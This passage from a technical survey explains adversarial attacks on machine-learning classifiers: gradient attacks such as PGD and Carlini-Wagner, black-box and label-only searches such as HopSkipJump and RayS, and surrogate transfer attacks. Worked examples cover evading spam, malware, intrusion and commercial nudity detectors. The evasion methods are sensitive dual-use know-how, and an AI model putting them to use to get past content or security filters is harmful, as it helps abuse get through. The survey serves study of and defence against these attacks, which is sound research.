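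Mądry and colleagues checked how often this happens in real networks by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should also withstand those attacks.

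The experiment supports this for small images and a limit on the largest change to any pixel. As they acknowledge, it cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. The conjecture also gives little reason to trust a failed attack when the gradient is uninformative, as it was for the flat networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked. The failure may only mean that the search was poor, although a successful attack does prove that an adversarial example exists within the budget.

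### Why a chosen output costs more than any wrong output

*Wild Patterns (2017)*, a survey, calls untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, "error-generic" and targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, "error-specific". A targeted attacker can never do better than an untargeted one, since any input that produces the chosen label also succeeds as an untargeted attack. How much harder it is to force a chosen label depends on how the classes lie around the input.

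For example, a classifier might have two features, x and y, and three classes. Class A scores x, class B scores y and class C scores −x, and the label is the class with the highest score. At the point (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −2, so the label is A.

The nearest wrong class is B. The attacker has to close a gap of 1 between x and y. The shortest way is to lower x by 0.5 and raise y by 0.5, a move of length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

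An attacker who wants class C has to make its score higher than those of both A and B. Lowering x by 2, to (0, 1), ties C with A, but B scores 1 there and C only 0, so the label is B. The shortest move that ties C with B has a length of 2.12 and leads to (0.5, −0.5), where A still scores highest. The nearest point where neither A nor B scores higher than C is (0, 0), at a distance of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and a tiny further step in the right direction changes the label to C. Forcing the chosen output therefore takes a move about three times as long as the shortest one that produces any wrong output.

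Carlini and Wagner built the competition between classes into the function they minimize:

|δ|² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of *t*, −κ)

The scores in f are the logits, the raw numbers a network computes before converting them into probabilities. While another class has the highest score, f is that score minus the target's. With κ = 0, f reaches zero once the target ties for the highest score, and the attack then minimizes only the size of the change. A higher κ makes the attack continue until the target's score exceeds every other score by at least κ.

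In the example with three classes, f is 4 at the starting point (2, 1), because A leads C by 2 − (−2). At (0, 1), B leads C by 1, so f is 1, and at (0, 0) f is 0. The constant c now multiplies f, so a higher c gives success more weight relative to closeness. With c = 2, the best compromise is (0.5, 0.5), where C still trails by 1. The smallest c that brings the attack to (0, 0) is 3. Nobody knows this value in advance for a network, so Carlini and Wagner search for it by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

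Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the best gave changes up to three times smaller than the worst. The usual loss, based on probabilities, did badly because its slope is tiny near a confidently classified image. They measured a slope about half a million times steeper at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the attack moves towards the target label without keeping the change small.

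Using logits also avoids the problem of flat scores. Carlini and Wagner attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a network's probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Earlier attacks failed because the gradients of these probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the logits instead and found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

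Their measurements on undefended networks show how much the choice of target matters. The figures are average straight-line distances, and the attack always succeeded.

| Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet photographs (Inception v3 network) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

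On MNIST, the hardest target class requires a change to the image about twice as large as the easiest does, and on ImageNet about seven times as large. The gap is probably wider on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes instead of ten. An attacker who accepts any class can choose from many similar to the picture, while the hardest class may have nothing in common with it. Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly chosen targets on ImageNet, so the true gap is probably larger.

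Even the hardest targets needed little visible change. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the ImageNet attack needed an average of 0.004 for the easiest target and 0.01 for the hardest, or about 1 and 2.5 of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary image file. The fast gradient sign method reached a random ImageNet target in only 2% of attempts, whatever the step size, while the version with many steps succeeded in 99%. A single step often moves an image out of its correct class but rarely into the particular class the attacker chose.

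For straight-line distance, Carlini and Wagner's attack was more precise than earlier ones but typically 10 to 100 times slower. Still, no attack in their comparison took more than a few minutes per image. DeepFool, a faster untargeted method, treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats this until the label switches. On the ImageNet network, it needed an average distance of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

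### Changing only a few features

All these methods spread the change over many pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead tried to alter as few features as possible, by any amount. Their method uses the Jacobian, a table that gives the slope of every output with respect to every input feature. For a target class *t*, the attacker reads two numbers from it for each feature:

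- α, the slope of the target's output
- β, the sum of the slopes of all the other outputs

A feature is worth increasing if α is positive and β is negative, and the algorithm ranks these features by α · |β|. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the algorithm looks at pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition, but their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both. The algorithm sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

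Papernot and colleagues tested this on LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits, and let the attack change at most 14.5% of the pixels. They started from 30,000 MNIST images and tried to turn each into all nine other digits. The attack produced the chosen digit in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. In a smaller test, darkening pixels instead had a success rate of 64.7%. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to imitate.

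The altered pixels are plainly visible, so the paper also tested whether people still read the digits correctly. When at most about 14% of the pixels had changed, participants gave the right digit about 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images. The changes made people misread a few more digits, but they fooled the network far more often.

Carlini and Wagner later developed an attack that changes fewer pixels. It starts with every pixel free to change, finds an adversarial example, stops changing the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer find one. On their MNIST network, it changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, while the better of two Jacobian variants changed 45. The Jacobian attack's search over pairs of pixels is also impractical for large images, since an ImageNet photograph would require about 2³⁶ operations at every step.

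*The Space of Adversarial Strategies (2022)* breaks gradient attacks into interchangeable parts, including the loss, the measure of perturbation size and any rule for ranking features. DeepFool, for instance, fits the same scheme as the Jacobian method but uses a different ranking rule. Attackers can therefore combine the parts to suit the inputs they can change.

### Inputs that still have to work

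A computed solution is useful only if the attacker can produce a real input that matches it. Even a digital image may not match exactly, because the optimizer treats brightness as a continuous number, while an image file stores one of 256 values. Most early work ignored this constraint, but rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if the attack stops working, adjust one pixel at a time until it works again.

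Malware has stricter requirements because the modified file must still run to be useful to the attacker. Biggio and colleagues studied a detector that counts keywords in PDF files, where each keyword names a type of embedded object. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format allows anyone to append a new version. They therefore required that the attack never lower a count.

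The same condition would make the spam filter 3a + b − 2c slightly harder to evade, because the spammer could no longer delete a sales word and would have to add two colleague words instead. In the PDF experiment, five to ten additional keywords were enough to evade a linear support vector machine almost every time, with the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files. A linear model's weights are the same for every input, so the attack kept adding the keyword that counted most towards classifying the file as harmless, and moved to the next only when that one reached the maximum count.

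The experiment altered keyword counts rather than finished files. This shortcut is reasonable here because, for example, inserting comments directly raises the comment count. Many other features are harder to control. If a detector counts every run of n characters, each edit changes several overlapping counts at once, and there may be no file with exactly the counts that the optimizer computed. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real object after each step of the search and choosing the feasible edit closest to the computed one. The Jacobian method has an advantage in such cases because it requires fewer edits.

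A printed pattern has to work through a camera, and the distance, angle and lighting change what the model receives. Carlini and Wagner cite the work of Kurakin and colleagues as evidence that adversarial examples can still fool a model after someone photographs them. But the attacker has to change the input more to allow for these disturbances. Suppose that in the example with three classes, the camera can shift the input by up to 0.5 in any direction. The crafted point then has to lie at least 0.5 inside the wrong class. Reaching the nearest wrong class now takes a change of 1.21 instead of 0.71, and reaching class C takes 2.78 instead of 2.24.

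When a camera films a real object, a change of angle moves every pixel of the pattern. To account for this, an attacker can simulate many views of the object and minimize the average loss over all of them. How well the attack works depends on how closely the simulation matches the actual camera and scene, so a test on image files alone is weak evidence of how a sticker on a road will perform.

### When the attacker has the parameters

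To use these methods, an attacker doesn't need to know everything about how the developer built the model. For example, Papernot and colleagues' attack on LeNet uses the network's design and parameters but not its training data. The methods do need gradients, which decision trees lack because their output changes in jumps. *Wild Patterns* notes that attackers can use more complex searches against such models, or compute the input on a smooth model that approximates the target.

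Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has everything these attacks require. Carlini and Wagner attacked a pre-trained ImageNet network instead of training their own. A company that deploys such a model unchanged gives attackers white-box access to it, even if its service returns only labels. Models shipped on smartphones are similarly exposed. Employees and contractors can have access too, and *SoK*, the survey by Papernot and colleagues, mentions insiders who know the model behind an intrusion detector.

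These methods are harder to use directly against a model that runs only on its owner's servers. An outsider cannot compute the model's gradient, so they must estimate it from the model's outputs or craft the input using a substitute model.

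## How does an attacker find the boundary from the model's answers alone?

An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradient can still send it inputs and read the answers. With unlimited queries, the attacker could always succeed by trying every possible input, but just 100 yes-or-no features allow about 10³⁰ different inputs. Whether the attack is practical therefore depends on how many queries a well-planned search needs.

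Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied this for filters that return only a label. Their attacker starts with one input that the filter flags, one that it accepts, and a cost for every possible input. The attacker is looking for an input that achieves the

minimum cost = the lowest cost(x) among all inputs x that the filter accepts.

The attack counts as efficient if it reaches this cost, or comes within a fixed factor of it, using a polynomial number of queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

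No efficient attack exists against some filters. Suppose a filter accepts only two of the 2ⁿ messages possible with a vocabulary of *n* words, and the attacker already has the less useful one. The attacker can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. By contrast, an attacker can learn a rule that flags a message only if it contains "cheap" and "watch" and lacks "meeting" in *n* queries. The attacker starts from a flagged message and adds or removes one word at a time, and each change that gets the message accepted reveals a word in the rule.

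### Locating a flat boundary

Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear filters, such as the spam filter that flags a message when 3a + b − 2c exceeds 4. Suppose the spammer doesn't know these numbers but sees that the filter flags the message (2, 1, 0) and accepts a colleague's message, (0, 1, 2). The first result uses the following search, which assumes that features can take any value, including fractions and negative numbers.

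1. Turn the flagged message into the accepted one, changing one feature at a time. Lowering *a* from 2 to 0 gives (0, 1, 0), which the filter accepts, so sales words count towards spam.
2. Find where the label switches between *a* = 0 and *a* = 2 by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. The filter accepts *a* = 1, flags 1.5 and flags 1.25, and the search closes in on (1, 1, 0).
3. Step back one unit to (2, 1, 0). This message is exactly one sales word away from the boundary.
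4. From there, search along each of the other features. The label switches when *b* falls by 3 or when *c* rises by 1.5.

Removing three links or adding 1.5 colleague words has the same effect as removing one sales word, so a link has 1/3 of a sales word's weight and a colleague word has −2/3 of it. The true weights of 3, 1 and −2 have the same ratios. The attacker needs only the ratios, because multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary. Lowd and Meek's own version steps to the accepted side in step 3, to (0, 1, 0). The crossings are then at +3 and −1.5, which gives the same weights.

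The attacker can now choose the best feature to change. With the costs used earlier (4 for removing a sales word, 1 for changing a link or a colleague word), adding colleague words is again the lowest-cost way to lower the score.

Each query in a binary search halves the remaining range, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth. The total number of queries is therefore roughly proportional to the number of features. Lowd and Meek proved that this method lets an attacker get as close to the minimum cost as they like, provided that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each feature.

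### Words that are either present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word occurs, so an attacker can't search along a feature in small steps. Lowd and Meek showed that for such filters it can be very hard even to tell whether a word matters. Suppose a filter has whole-number weights and a whole-number threshold, except for one word with a weight of 0.5. This word can change the label only if the weights of some other words add up exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether a list of numbers contains such a combination is the subset sum problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

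The spammer can evade the filter without solving this problem. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists every way it differs from the ideal advertisement. It then shortens the list by undoing single changes, or by replacing two changes with a new one, as long as the filter still accepts the message. When neither move works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

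To see why, suppose another accepted message needed fewer than half as many changes as the list on which the algorithm stopped. Its changes would have to lower the score more than twice as much on average, so one of them could replace the two least useful changes on the list. The algorithm would have found this replacement and continued. The guarantee requires every change to count equally.

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could add or remove only words that were in the two starting messages or on a word list. The researchers used three lists, one with 23,000 English words and two with 1,000 words each, and ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times.

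| Filter | Word list | Median number of changed words | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
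| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every combination, at least half of the messages needed no more than 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more. With the shorter lists, the attack took roughly a tenth as many queries and only a few more word changes. However, the table leaves out the runs that failed at the start because the spammer couldn't switch the label by exchanging words in the body of the message. These made up 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the maximum entropy filter.

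Nine thousand test messages is a lot for one advertisement, although a spammer can reuse what they learn. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze and expected an attacker who knows something about spam to need far fewer queries.

### Evading a filter without learning it

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the whole boundary and then picks a point beyond it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that evasion doesn't require this much knowledge. They considered classifiers whose flagged or accepted inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such classifiers include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

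Suppose the flagged set is convex and the cost is the total size of all changes, weighted by feature. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. With *n* features, the diamond has 2*n* corners, each of which changes a single feature. Because the flagged set is convex, a filter that flags every corner also flags everything inside the diamond, and the minimum cost is above C. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has an input that costs C, so the minimum is at most C. The attacker can therefore find the minimum by a binary search on C.

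With the same costs as before, the search on the spam filter starts from (2, 1, 0), which scores 7. The table shows the scores at the three corners that score below 7.

| C | Fewer sales words | Fewer links | More colleague words | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 6 | 5 | minimum above 1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 (accepted) | minimum at most 2 |
| 1.41 | no longer needed | no longer needed | 4.17 | minimum above 1.41 |
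| 1.68 | no longer needed | no longer needed | 3.64 (accepted) | minimum at most 1.68 |

The spammer sees only the labels and never learns how much a link or a sales word counts, but the labels are enough to approach the true minimum of 1.5. The filter flagged the other corners at C = 2, so by convexity it also flags every smaller change in those directions, and the spammer can ignore them.

An attacker can evade the filter without locating the whole boundary. The attacker needs only one input that would evade the filter with close to the smallest possible change under every classifier consistent with the answers so far, even if those classifiers disagree completely about the rest of the space. For convex sets in general, learning the whole boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with *n*. When the flagged set is convex, the best algorithm by Nelson and colleagues finds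 an evading input with a number of queries proportional to L + √L · *n*, where L is the number of halvings that the desired precision requires. They also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least *n* queries and at least L.

If the accepted set is the convex one, checking corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch the set along an edge or a face. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks inside the accepted set, and the number of queries grows roughly as *n*⁵. That growth is polynomial, but for 100 features *n*⁵ is ten billion, which is more test messages than any spammer will send.

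The type of cost matters too. If the cost is the ordinary straight-line distance and the flagged set is convex, the inputs within a given cost form a ball, which has no corners to check. An accepted region can then lie between any two directions that the attacker has tried. Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum takes, in the worst case, at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((*n* − 2)/2)

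queries. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, this is more than 10³⁷.

Both sets of results also assume that the attacker knows the features, can freely query any combination of them, and faces a classifier that doesn't change during the search. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real spammer has to send actual e-mails and may not see every answer. The guarantees fail for neural networks for a more basic reason: usually, neither side of the boundary is convex. Attackers therefore rely on methods that work well in experiments but have no such guarantee.

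### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a model returns its confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient and then proceed much as a white-box attacker would. This is a score-based attack. The simplest estimate uses finite differences. For each feature, the attacker raises and lowers its value by a small amount *h* and computes

slope ≈ (score after raising − score after lowering) / 2*h*.

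A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient takes more than 300,000 queries. In 2017, Chen, Zhang and colleagues made the approach more practical with ZOO, an attack that updates only some of the pixels at each step.

Another approach is to change all features at once in a random direction, observe how much the score changes, and average over several directions. Each direction counts in proportion to the change in score it produced:

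estimated gradient = average of (change in score × direction).

Suppose a spammer starts with the message (2, 2, 2), which scores 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 and so lies on the spam filter's boundary. The spammer then tries four variations.

| Direction for (a, b, c) | New message | Score | Change in score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | (3, 3, 3) | 6 | 2 | spam |
| (+1, +1, −1) | (3, 3, 1) | 10 | 6 | spam |
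| (+1, −1, −1) | (3, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | spam |
| (+1, −1, +1) | (3, 1, 3) | 4 | 0 | not spam |

For links, the average is (2 + 6 − 4 − 0)/4 = 1. The same calculation gives 3 for sales words and −2 for colleague words, so the estimate is exact. If the spammer had tried only the first two directions, the estimate would have been (4, 4, −2), which overstates the effect of links but still shows which way to change each feature.

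Random directions usually don't fit together as perfectly as the four in this example, so the estimate is noisy. The attacker can reduce the noise by making more queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used this kind of estimate against image classifiers in 2018. A year later, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry reduced the number of queries further by taking into account that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next.

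An attacker often needs only a rough estimate of the slopes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when they got the sign of the slope right for only the 20 to 30% of pixel values with the largest slopes.

An attacker can also work without gradients. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, changes the colour of a randomly placed square in the image and keeps the change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the others. It repeats this with squares that get smaller as the attack goes on. Because the method doesn't estimate gradients, it can also work against models whose gradients are misleading.

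### Following the boundary with labels only

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's final label. Small changes to most inputs don't change the label, so the attacker can't use them to work out which direction is better. The attacker therefore starts with an input that already gets a different label from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label different.

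Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the first such method, Boundary Attack. It takes small random steps near the boundary and keeps a step only if the image is still misclassified and closer to the original. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods reduced this by a factor of ten to a thousand.

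HopSkipJump replaces most of the blind steps with an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary:

1. Start with a misclassified input.
2. Use binary search on the line between this input and the original to find a point just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
3. From there, take small steps in many random directions and query each result.
4. Average the directions, counting those that keep the label wrong as positive and reversing those that restore the correct label.
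5. Move in the resulting direction, starting with a large step and halving it until the result is misclassified.
6. Return to step 2 and search towards the original again.

The filter calls three of the messages around (2, 2, 2) spam and one not spam. To find the direction in which messages look more like spam, the spammer adds the first three directions, subtracts the fourth and divides by four, which gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). All three signs are right, but the relative sizes are lost because the spammer sees only labels, so a change of 6 in the score counts the same as a change of 2. With more random directions, the sizes would gradually reappear, since a feature with a large weight decides the label more often.

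The method works only near the boundary. If a message scores 20, every small step from it would still produce the answer "spam". HopSkipJump therefore keeps returning to the boundary, which takes relatively few queries. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran it on an ImageNet classifier, it used about 93% of its queries to estimate directions and 7% to measure distances.

Other attacks search for the direction in which the original input is closest to the boundary, where the label first switches. OPT measures this distance along many slightly different directions, with a full binary search each time, and uses the results to estimate how to change direction. Sign-OPT uses one query per direction to check only whether the boundary is closer. RayS is designed for limits on the largest change to any pixel, so it changes every pixel by the same amount and decides only whether to make it brighter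 or darker. It reverses this choice for a whole region at a time, starting with large regions and moving to smaller ones, and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer.

Debenedetti and colleagues compared these attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The table shows how many queries each attack needed before the median change reached the same size.

| Attack | Median queries | Size of the change |
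|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | straight-line distance of 10 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | straight-line distance of 10 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | straight-line distance of 10 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | straight-line distance of 10 |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | at most 8/255 per pixel value |
| RayS | 328 | at most 8/255 per pixel value |

These changes are much larger than the average of 0.32, or about 1/255 per pixel value, that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacks needed for the easiest target on another ImageNet network. The comparison is rough because the networks and image sizes differ. With a few hundred queries, an attacker can find a change that is often hard to see but still far from the smallest possible. RayS stops improving early, and HopSkipJump finds smaller changes if it has enough queries.

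All the runs in the table were untargeted. A targeted attacker must start from an image of the chosen class and stay within that class, which generally takes more queries. This partly explains why estimates of the number of queries vary so much. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) estimates that decision-based attacks need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

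### Better starting directions

Recent research has focused on searching along directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) guides the search with hints from a surrogate model, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to reach a small distance in fewer steps. *GuidedRay* (2026) covers the harder targeted case.

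Liu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks waste queries because they start in a poor direction. RayS, for example, starts by making every pixel brighter. On ResNet-50, the boundary in that direction is on average 0.518 away on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, more than 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. Liu and colleagues instead generate a starting pattern from the image itself, which takes no queries and puts more of the change in the spatial frequencies that vary most in the unaltered image. The boundary in this direction is on average 0.078 away, about two and a half times the limit.

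Their attack, DPAttack, then improves the pattern by flipping the signs of connected runs of pixels that start with the same sign. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values but only 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, so the attack has fewer choices to test. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack succeeded more often and needed fewer queries than earlier decision-based attacks, especially when queries were scarce. They tested it on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, on CLIP (a model trained on images and captions), and on commercial services.

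The shorter starting distance was measured directly, but its explanation is less certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. For ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and this variation was above 0.9 in both colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, the channel to which networks are most sensitive. The patterns may therefore work partly because they change neighbouring pixels together, as square patches do.

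### Finding many accepted inputs

The attacks so far disguise one particular input. An attacker may instead want many accepted inputs and care little what they look like. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) simulates an attacker who knows the features and their ranges but not the type of classifier, its parameters or its training data. The attack has three phases, called seed, explore and exploit.

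Sethi and Kantardzic tested two ways of attacking a model using only its answers. In their experiments, the attacker begins with a seed phase, guessing at random until the model accepts an input. The attacker then makes 1,000 queries in the explore phase and produces 2,000 attack inputs in the exploit phase.

The "anchor points" attack makes random changes to inputs that the classifier has already accepted, and each newly accepted input becomes a starting point for more changes. The changes become larger when the classifier accepts many of them and smaller when it rejects many. To create an attack input, the attacker picks two accepted inputs, alters both slightly and takes a random point on the line between them.

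To find the boundary, the "reverse engineering" attack repeatedly takes one accepted and one rejected input, goes to the point halfway between them and steps at a right angle to the line joining them. This produces queries that are close to the boundary and spread out along it. The attacker then trains a linear surrogate model on the answers and tests candidate inputs on the surrogate without querying the deployed model.

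Sethi and Kantardzic tested anchor-point and reverse-engineering attacks on ten data sets, including spam, network intrusions and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. On average, linear classifiers let through about 98% of the anchor-point inputs and 91% of the reverse-engineering inputs. Google's Cloud Prediction service, which kept its type of model secret, let through 97% to 100% of both kinds on the three security data sets.

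The surrogate didn't have to be accurate. On the intrusion data, it classified only 55% of the original examples correctly, but 93% of the attack inputs built with it got past the real classifier. On the spam data, the surrogate was 48% accurate, and all of the attack inputs built with it got past Google's service. As in the theory of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker only has to know one accepted region well.

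The type of classifier mattered more than these averages show. Against a decision tree trained on the spam data, the anchor-point attack succeeded only 8% of the time and reverse engineering 11%. The tree relied on a few key features, which random changes to all features tended to miss. Against random forests, which combine many trees, reverse engineering succeeded 98% of the time on the spam data but only 27% on the intrusion data.

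These success rates also overstate the threat, because Sethi and Kantardzic counted any accepted input as a successful attack without checking whether it would still work as spam or as an intrusion. On five of the ten data sets, the linear classifier accepted more than 90% of the inputs tried in the anchor-point search, so almost any point in that part of the feature space would have counted as a success. The experiments show that classifiers accept large regions far from their training data, but finding a useful attack within those regions is harder.

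Sethi and Kantardzic tested whether an operator could stop the attack by blocking everything close to earlier attack inputs. This blocked an average of 45% of a second wave of anchor-point inputs. On eight of the ten data sets, it blocked none of the reverse-engineering inputs, because those inputs were more spread out.

### What a query costs

Counting every query equally makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. On a social media site that removes banned pictures, however, posting a harmless photo costs almost nothing, while posting a picture that the filter catches may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore distinguish flagged queries, which the model assigns to the class that the attacker wants to avoid, from all others. Their measure is

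cost = total queries × basic price + flagged queries × extra price of being flagged.

The standard attacks do poorly by this measure. In the comparison on ResNet-50, the model flagged at least half of the queries from every method. HopSkipJump made 953 flagged queries to reach a straight-line distance of 10, and RayS made 244 to reach the limit of 8/255. Among the attacks in their original form, those that made fewer queries in total also made fewer flagged ones, so counting only flagged queries leaves their order unchanged. Redesigning the attacks to make fewer flagged queries changes the order.

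The redesign starts with the search for the boundary between an accepted and a flagged input. Binary search uses the fewest queries, but about half of them are flagged. An attacker can instead start at the accepted input and move towards the flagged one in small steps, stopping at the first flagged query. Suppose the line between the two inputs is divided into 10,000 positions.

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
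|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | about 14 | about 7 |
| Steps of 100 positions, then single positions | up to 200 | 2 |
| Single positions throughout | up to 10,000 | 1 |

If an ordinary query costs one cent, the two-stage search is cheaper than halving when being flagged costs more than about 37 cents extra. Searching every position is cheapest only when that extra cost exceeds about 98 dollars.

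The new search helps only with measuring distances. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT spend most of their queries checking single points around the boundary, where about half the random directions lead to the flagged side and each answer is a simple yes or no. OPT measures a full distance for every direction, which made it the slowest method in the comparison. With the new search, each measurement takes only one flagged query and gives far more information than a yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this version of OPT needed fewer flagged queries than the original versions of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, but far more queries in total.

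The redesigned RayS offered the best trade-off between flagged and total queries. On three image tasks, it reached the limit of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but made about two to three and a half times as many queries in total. A redesigned HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That trade-off makes sense only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

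Debenedetti and colleagues also tried both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, using 200 images. The original needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the redesigned version needed 79. Changes of this size are visible but leave the picture's content clear. The commercial system was harder to fool than the laboratory models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, whose brightness steps are too coarse to capture the tiny improvements in distance the attack normally relies on.

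*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that this approach treats unflagged queries as free. The redesigned attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which takes time and money. The paper therefore builds attacks around a chosen ratio of the cost of a flagged query to that of an unflagged one. The ratio is 1 for standard attacks and infinite for attacks that minimize only flagged queries. An attacker who has to buy a new account after every few suspensions falls somewhere in between. Operators can also detect attacks that avoid flags by checking for long series of nearly identical inputs.

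## Why does an input crafted on one model work on another?

Models trained for the same task often have similar decision boundaries. An attacker can therefore compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and send only the finished input to the target. The attack transfers if the input also fools the target.

Suppose the spammer trains a surrogate filter on their own mail and gets the rule "flag if 2a + b − 3c exceeds 3". The deployed filter still flags a message when 3a + b − 2c exceeds 4. The advertisement (2, 1, 0) scores 5 on the surrogate. With one colleague word added, it scores 2 and passes the surrogate, but the deployed filter scores it 5 and flags it. With two colleague words, it scores −1 on the surrogate and 3 on the deployed filter, so it passes both. The spammer doesn't know the deployed filter's weights, but can allow for the difference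 by going well past the surrogate's boundary.

### Building a surrogate from the target's labels

Early transfer attacks required a large set of labelled examples to train the surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement by using the target's outputs as labels. The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for customers and returned only labels.

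1. Collect a small seed set. The researchers used 150 digits from the MNIST test set. In a second run, they used 100 digits that they had drawn themselves on a laptop's trackpad.
2. Send each image to the target and record the label.
3. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by 0.1, up or down, according to the sign of the surrogate's slope for the label that the target gave.
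5. Return to step 2 with the larger set, and stop after six rounds of additions.
6. Craft adversarial examples on the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method and send them to the target.

Step 4 places the new images where the surrogate's output changes fastest, because labels there are the most informative about the boundary. When the researchers added random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds.

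They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The most query-efficient surrogate for these was a logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. All the attacks in the table changed each pixel by 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Target | Surrogate | Queries | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | neural network, hand-drawn seed | 6,400 | 78.72% |
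| Amazon | logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | logistic regression, extending only a random part of the set in later rounds | 2,000 | 97.72% |

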